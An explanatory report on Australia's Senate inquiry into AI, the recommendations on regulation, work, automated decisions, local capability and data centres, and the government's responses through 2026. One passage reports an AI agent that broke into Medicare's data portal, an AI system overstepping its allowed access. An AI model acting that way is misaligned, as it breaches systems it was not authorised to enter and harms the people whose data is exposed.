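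Several people, including Greg Sadler, chief executive of Good Ancestors, called for an oversight body such as an AI safety institute, which could test models independently. The Kingston AI Group, an association of Australian AI professors, wanted an audit body that would hold companies to their claims about their products, much as food safety authorities do. Good Ancestors also cited a University of Queensland survey in which the public ranked compulsory audits before release as its second-highest priority.

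The committee called the prevention of catastrophic uses "a key consideration" for regulation, yet it recommended neither a safety institute nor an audit body. This left a gap in its plan, because Recommendation 3 would have required developers to test their models, but the government would have needed its own experts to judge the quality of those tests. Pocock addressed this gap in his additional comments by calling for a safety institute.

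### The government's answer

The government did not pass the AI Act that the committee recommended, but it did create an AI Safety Institute, which the committee had not recommended. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that the new body would evaluate emerging AI capabilities and share what it learned. The institute received A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and will get A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. It tests frontier models and advises ministers and regulators, but it is not a regulator.

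The National AI Plan followed on 2 December 2025. The government decided to keep existing laws as the basis for dealing with AI and to introduce "targeted laws where needed", according to its *Keep Australians safe*. This was close to what DIGI and the Governance Institute had asked for. The ten guardrails remained only as advice. In October 2025 the National AI Centre had condensed an earlier voluntary version of them into six practices in its voluntary guidance for businesses.

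The Australian Government formally responded to the committee on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the final report, although the Senate expects ministers to reply within three. It answered by theme and did not say whether it accepted or rejected each recommendation. It dealt with Recommendations 1 to 3 in a single part on safety and regulation, along with four other recommendations from the final report, three from the interim report and two of Pocock's. There it repeated that "established laws remain the foundation", which amounts to rejecting Recommendation 1. The government addressed the Greens' first recommendation in its parts on data centres and AI adoption, not under regulation.

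### A change of direction in 2026

Three months later, the government began planning new law after all. On 15 July 2026 it set up an Office of AI to design and legislate mandatory standards. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes standards that would cover large data centres' use of energy and water and protect Australian creators' copyright, which suggests that safety was not yet the main concern.

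Ministers also published a list of safety priorities that month, including a duty of care for online services, more privacy reform and rules for automated decisions by government. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, welcomed the renewed energy but questioned whether the plan was coherent. Ministers were still not proposing an AI Act, and in August Clayton Utz described a single economy-wide framework as "ruled-out". The firm expected legislation on the standards in early 2027.

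Parliament created a joint committee in August and gave it until 30 November to report. In September, the American company OpenAI revealed that one of its AI agents, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had broken into a data portal in June. The portal belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The joint committee sent early advice to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also proposed that companies be required to give security agencies early access to new models before they could train them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told the committee that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of safety incidents.

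Accusations that the government had vetted the inquiry's letter soon called the committee's independence into question (The Queenslander, *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted*, 2026). The AI researcher Toby Walsh thought the members had been too gentle with Kwon. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reported that the deputy chair, Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied the harder questions himself.

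On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator that can impose "significant penalties". Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the planned law will apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. They will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep those models secure throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government. The AI Safety Institute will carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), so it will have a role in enforcement but will not be the regulator.

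The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. One commits it only to considering criminal law reforms, possibly including an offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm.

The joint committee's final report made more than 40 recommendations later in November. It supported an AI safety regulator and a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI, as Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported on 24 November. None of this was law by early December.

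The November plan comes closest to Recommendation 3, because it would put special duties on the developers of powerful models. It covers only frontier companies, not every general-purpose model, but it avoids the confusion between models and uses. It does much less to meet Recommendations 1 and 2. The company that supplies the plumbing shop's model might have to let government testers examine it, but a power company that used the model to cut off customers would still be subject only to existing law.

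## What did the committee recommend on work, automated decisions, local AI and data centres?

The committee's other seven recommendations concerned workplaces, automated decisions, Australia's own AI industry and data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. Most did not depend on an AI Act, because ministers could carry them out by extending safety and privacy laws or by spending money. The government's preference for existing law was therefore less of an obstacle here.

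### Work

Unions and employers disagreed about how many jobs AI would destroy. The Victorian Trades Hall Council, which represents the state's unions, feared the loss of "thousands of livelihoods" in fields from trucking to legal services. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry cited an International Labour Organization estimate that AI could fully automate only 2.3 per cent of jobs worldwide but could boost 13 per cent. Job losses could exceed 2.3 per cent, because an employer can cut staff without automating any whole job. If software saves each of ten clerks a tenth of their time, the office may need only nine.

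The Finance Sector Union said the jobs most exposed to AI required less education, and that people who lost them were unlikely to get the new jobs AI created. Other witnesses worried that AI would take over the simple tasks through which apprentices and trainees learn a trade. The committee expected AI mainly to support existing jobs, but thought job losses would fall hardest on women and poorer people.

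The committee also heard about employers using AI to manage workers. The Trades Hall Council described employers logging keystrokes, reading emails and tracking workers with cameras, then using the data to judge performance. The shop assistants' union said rostering apps changed shifts without the consultation that workplace agreements require. It said casual workers had to keep checking the app for shifts, and carers found it harder to get hours they could work.

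The senators asked Amazon about its Australian operations. The company had used AI-powered cameras and wearable devices in American vans and warehouses, and the French data protection authority had fined it €32 million for "excessively intrusive" monitoring of warehouse staff. According to the Parliament of Australia's chapter on industry and workers, Amazon replied that its Australian operations did not use the technology behind the French fine and that it would support "reasonable limits regarding surveillance". This answer does not cover any other technology Amazon may use to track its Australian workers.

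Several witnesses, including unions and companies that sell AI, wanted to treat AI at work as a safety hazard. Australian safety law requires employers to identify risks to health, remove or reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable, and consult the workers affected. Workers can stop work if they face serious and imminent danger. If a warehouse wanted software that set each packer's hourly target, the employer would have to consider whether the targets could cause injury or stress, discuss them with the packers, and perhaps cap the pace or guarantee breaks. The law would not have to mention the software, so it would not go out of date when the technology changed.

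The Australian Council of Trade Unions cited data showing that workplaces where staff had a say in adopting AI reported fewer hazards, such as long hours and heavy loads. This doesn't prove that consultation reduces hazards, since well-run workplaces may be more likely to consult. But Nicholas Davis of the University of Technology Sydney had found that workers in nursing, retail and the public service were "invisible bystanders" when employers introduced AI, although they are often the first to see a system fail.

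In Recommendation 6, the committee asked the government to apply the workplace safety framework to AI. This would not address every harm, because safety law protects health rather than fairness. For example, a program that rejects a woman's job application because most past recruits were men does not injure her. Recommendation 5 could cover such cases, because it would define high-risk AI to clearly include AI that "impacts on the rights of people at work".

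Automated CV screening is a fairly easy case because it can determine whether someone gets a job at all, and discrimination law entitles applicants to equal treatment. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, Amazon built a recruitment tool that learned from mostly male CVs to favour men for technical jobs. The definition would still need to mention recruitment, because an applicant is not yet "at work".

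Keystroke monitoring is harder to classify. A program that only counts keystrokes may not be AI, and the counting alone only takes away some of the worker's privacy. Workers have much more to lose if AI turns the counts into performance scores that their employer uses to discipline or dismiss them.

The industry department thought that software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records would probably not be high-risk. The committee disagreed, because a payroll error can leave someone unpaid. By that reasoning, Recommendation 5 could cover much ordinary office software.

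McGrath and Reynolds opposed Recommendation 5 as red tape. They objected to treating *all* AI used by people at work as high-risk. The committee had not proposed this, but the payroll example makes their worry understandable. They supported Recommendation 6 only for "legitimate" health and safety risks, and did not accept that keystroke and email monitoring was "dehumanising". This condition may exclude less than they intended, because safety law covers psychological health and the Trades Hall Council's complaint was partly that surveillance causes stress and burnout.

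They also supported Recommendation 7, under which the government would consult workers, employers and their organisations on any further rules. But they did not want the recommendation to make businesses consult their own staff about AI beyond what existing law required.

The committee said it did not have time to examine job losses, surveillance and management by algorithm in detail, and left them to a House of Representatives inquiry. According to ACS's *Using AI to hire workers is high risk*, that inquiry agreed in its 2025 report that AI used in human resources should count as high-risk, and called employers' surveillance and data collection "concerning and excessive".

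Recommendation 5 lapsed with the guardrails, because without them there was no legal definition of high-risk AI to extend. Recommendation 6 had better prospects. In April 2026 the Australian Government said that a review of the model safety laws, on which most states base their own, was considering AI. But the review had not yet given ministers its final report, and the government did not commit to any change. In response to Recommendation 7, it promised to continue three-way talks with unions and business.

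The government also offered some reassurance about jobs. Jobs and Skills Australia, its workforce adviser, had found in a 2025 study that only 4 per cent of workers were in occupations highly exposed to automation. It found no large-scale displacement and did not expect the biggest effects on employment for at least a decade. But it had assessed exposure using the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. This matters for the forecast, though not for the finding that mass job losses had not yet happened, because AI had become far more capable by the time the government cited the study.

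### Automated decisions

Automated decision-making (ADM) means using computers to make decisions about people, or to guide the officials who make them. It does not have to involve AI, and Robodebt, Australia's most notorious case, did not.

Robodebt was an unlawful federal scheme that claimed debts from welfare recipients in the second half of the 2010s. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had told the welfare agency. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they received benefits and truthfully reported no income. The agency then demanded money back unless the person could disprove the debt.

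A royal commission under Catherine Holmes reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It made 57 recommendations, including a body to monitor automated decisions by government, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Holmes also wanted a consistent legal framework under which people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms.

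In Recommendation 12, the Senate committee asked the government to create the framework for automated decision-making (ADM) and the body to monitor it. The committee had good reason to want a monitoring body. The Attorney-General's Department told the senators that it had not comprehensively audited how widely federal agencies used ADM, and a 2024 report had found ADM in every New South Wales government portfolio.

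Recommendation 11 would give people a right to ask for "meaningful information" about how an organisation made a largely automated decision that had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The proposal came from a review of the Privacy Act and would apply to businesses as well as government. The Law Council of Australia wanted organisations to disclose the training data, the system's rules and the steps taken against bias, not just the fact that AI had been involved. These details would help a lawyer or an auditor, but a person refused a loan would probably learn more from being told which facts had counted against them.

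Both kinds of explanation are difficult with generative AI, which can give different answers to the same question. Castlepoint Systems, an Australian software company, argued that large language models were unsuitable for decisions that could harm someone, because nobody could trace their reasoning from end to end. Anton van den Hengel, an AI professor at the University of Adelaide, was more optimistic about bias, saying researchers can measure it more easily in a machine than in a person. But a research centre on automated decisions told the committee that attempts to correct bias in a system's outputs had not yet proved effective.

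McGrath and Reynolds reserved their position on Recommendation 11 until the department had finished consulting on the framework. On Recommendation 12, they said only that government systems should fit with the guardrails, provided the guardrails defined high-risk AI by principles. Shoebridge, for the Greens, supported both recommendations and also proposed that government should use ADM without human intervention only where it leaves the people concerned better off.

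On one reading of this rule, a computer could grant a pension but only a person could refuse one. That would have stopped a fully automated Robodebt. However, an official who approved a hundred debts an hour without checking them would satisfy the rule, so it would need a standard for what counts as human intervention. It is also unclear whether "better off" refers to the result or the process. Some applicants might be better off with a quick automated refusal than with a six-month wait for the same answer from a person.

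The government did pass one disclosure requirement. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they largely automate and what kinds of personal information they use to make them. For example, a lender might have to state that it uses income and repayment history in automated credit decisions, but it would not have to tell an applicant why it had refused them a loan.

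Only the individual right would do that, and the government became less definite about it. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government had agreed in 2023 to amend the Privacy Act to include the right. In April 2026 the government was "considering" the proposal as part of its work on automated decision-making in government services, so it was unclear whether people could use the right against a bank or an insurer.

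The framework was also unfinished. The government said the framework would cover automation with or without AI, but gave no date for it and did not describe the monitoring body. That month the independent MP Kate Chaney warned in *Automated decision-makes risks putting aged and disability care risk of new ‘Robodebt’* (2026) that without a clear framework Australia could repeat Robodebt in aged care and disability services.

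### Local AI capability

In Recommendation 4, the committee asked the government to keep increasing its support for "sovereign AI capability", especially in fields where Australia already had an advantage, and to include First Nations perspectives. The term has several meanings. In its submission, the national science agency CSIRO defined it as the ability to use a technology well "in the absence of any inputs sourced from other countries". Australia could hardly meet that definition, because it would need foreign chips to train a large model. In a separate report, CSIRO set a more realistic standard, under which a country should be able to control how it uses a model and cope if a foreign owner raises the price, changes the model or withdraws it.

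The main dispute was over whether Australia should build its own foundation model, a general-purpose model on which developers base other products. Van den Hengel thought the model would matter less than the skills and infrastructure Australians would gain by building it. He also feared that foreign AI companies would take profits from Australian mining and farming, much as Google and Uber had done in other markets. Other supporters said a local model would better reflect Australian law and culture.

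Cost was a strong argument against building an Australian model. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Developing the AI industry in Australia*, CSIRO estimated that a computing cluster like the one thought to have trained recent ChatGPT models would cost about A$563 million, or close to A$1 billion with other expenses. Adapting an existing model to Australian data would cost about A$100 million. Monash University doubted that any Australian project could compete with the large technology companies, and preferred an international effort to build an open model. Davis advised against a "moonshot-style effort". A government that paid for one model would also soon have had to pay for another to keep up with foreign competitors.

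The committee sided with the Productivity Commission, which favoured smaller specialised models and products built on other companies' general-purpose models. This was probably a better use of public money, but it left Australia exposed to the risk CSIRO had described, that a foreign owner might withdraw its model. Businesses can reduce that risk by adapting models they can download and run themselves.

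McGrath and Reynolds agreed that sovereign capability was important but did not endorse more spending. Shoebridge wanted the government to consult on a national AI strategy that would combine local capability with support for workers and environmental goals.

In April 2026 the government listed A$362 million in research grants, A$47 million for a graduate training programme, A$17 million for centres that help small businesses adopt AI, and A$1 billion for critical technologies, including AI, under an investment fund. It described all of these as existing support, and the A$1 billion is not for AI alone, so the figures do not show that funding had risen as the committee asked. In December 2025 it had announced a newer measure, an "AI Accelerator" with funding rounds in 2026 and 2027 for partnerships between businesses and researchers. In line with the committee's advice, the government did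 not propose an Australian foundation model. It offered First Nations businesses guidance on adopting AI but listed no funding specifically for First Nations AI projects.

In November 2026 Parliament's new joint committee on AI suggested reserving some computing capacity for domestic use as another way to make Australia less dependent on foreign suppliers, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Reserved capacity would help local researchers and companies that cannot afford their own machines, but would also require more data centres in Australia.

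### Data centres

One witness told the 2024 inquiry that data centres might account for about 5 per cent of Australia's energy use, and that some projections put the share at 8 to 15 per cent by 2030. Data centres in Ireland used about 13 to 14 per cent of the country's electricity in 2020. Dylan McConnell, an energy researcher, said that planning for Australia's electricity grid had not allowed for such extreme growth. He found it hard to learn how much power data centres used, because their owners treated the information as commercially sensitive.

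Data centres also need water to cool their computers. In West Des Moines, Iowa, a centre built for GPT-4 drew about 6 per cent of the district's water at the height of summer. The committee cited one estimate that an earlier ChatGPT model used a tablespoon of water per query, and another that it used 500 millilitres for every 26 queries. The committee described the second estimate as roughly four times higher, but 500 millilitres for 26 queries is 19 millilitres each, or about a tablespoon. The effect on a town depends more on where a company builds its data centre than on how much water each query uses. A supercomputing centre in Western Australia cools its machines with groundwater and returns the water to the aquifer.

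Google said it had cut the energy needed to train a model by up to 100 times, and Microsoft and Amazon also described more efficient methods. The committee did not expect these improvements to reduce total consumption, because demand for AI was growing so fast. Microsoft's emissions had risen by 30 per cent since 2020, largely because of its data centres. However, the committee considered Australia's climate policies a robust way to deal with the industry's emissions, as long as energy planners accounted for AI.

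Recommendation 13 was vague compared with this evidence. The committee recommended a "coordinated, holistic approach" to make the growth of AI infrastructure sustainable, valuable to Australians and in the national interest. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on the environment*, the committee considered complete and accurate information "critical" for planning energy and water supplies. But it did not recommend requiring companies to report their energy and water use.

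The Coalition supported Recommendation 13, which required little of anyone. Shoebridge's proposal for the Greens was more specific. It called for a roadmap with new building standards for data centres, incentives to use renewable energy, plans for recycling water and hardware, and benchmarks for energy and water use. The roadmap would also include reporting on each centre's environmental effects over its whole life, which would have dealt with McConnell's complaint about secrecy.

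The government first chose a voluntary approach. In April 2026 it was working with the states on principles to encourage data centres that served the national interest, and on ways to coordinate approvals for projects that followed those principles. It also wanted to attract investment, and noted that Australia had received US$6.7 billion for data centres in 2024, the second-highest figure in the world.

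On 13 May the Senate set up another inquiry, this one into AI and data centres. Its terms of reference cover the effects of data centres on communities, water and energy, how well existing rules manage their growth, and deals between the government and global AI companies. Senator Sarah Hanson-Young said in the Australian Greens' *Greens secure parliamentary inquiry into AI data centres* (2026) that Australia's AI regulations were "lagging far behind" the technology companies. Mansour, Thomas and colleagues pointed out in *Watts on the line?* (2026) that the industry already faced an inquiry in New South Wales and several government consultations. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026), the committee was to report by 16 November 2026.

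The government changed its approach before then. The mandatory standards it assigned to the Office of AI in July were closer to the Greens' benchmarks than to its own voluntary principles. In September the government asked for public comment on AI training and large data centres in *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the prime minister's department.

The joint committee's November report supported building more data centres and training advanced models in Australia, under national standards for energy and water. Pocock, who also sat on that committee, dissented. He wanted to pause all approvals until strict rules were in force, ban gas as a main source of power and charge data centres 5 per cent of their revenue, according to *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper. Multinational companies can shift profits to another country, so a levy on revenue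 is harder to avoid than a tax on profits, but data centres would have to pay the levy even when they made a loss.
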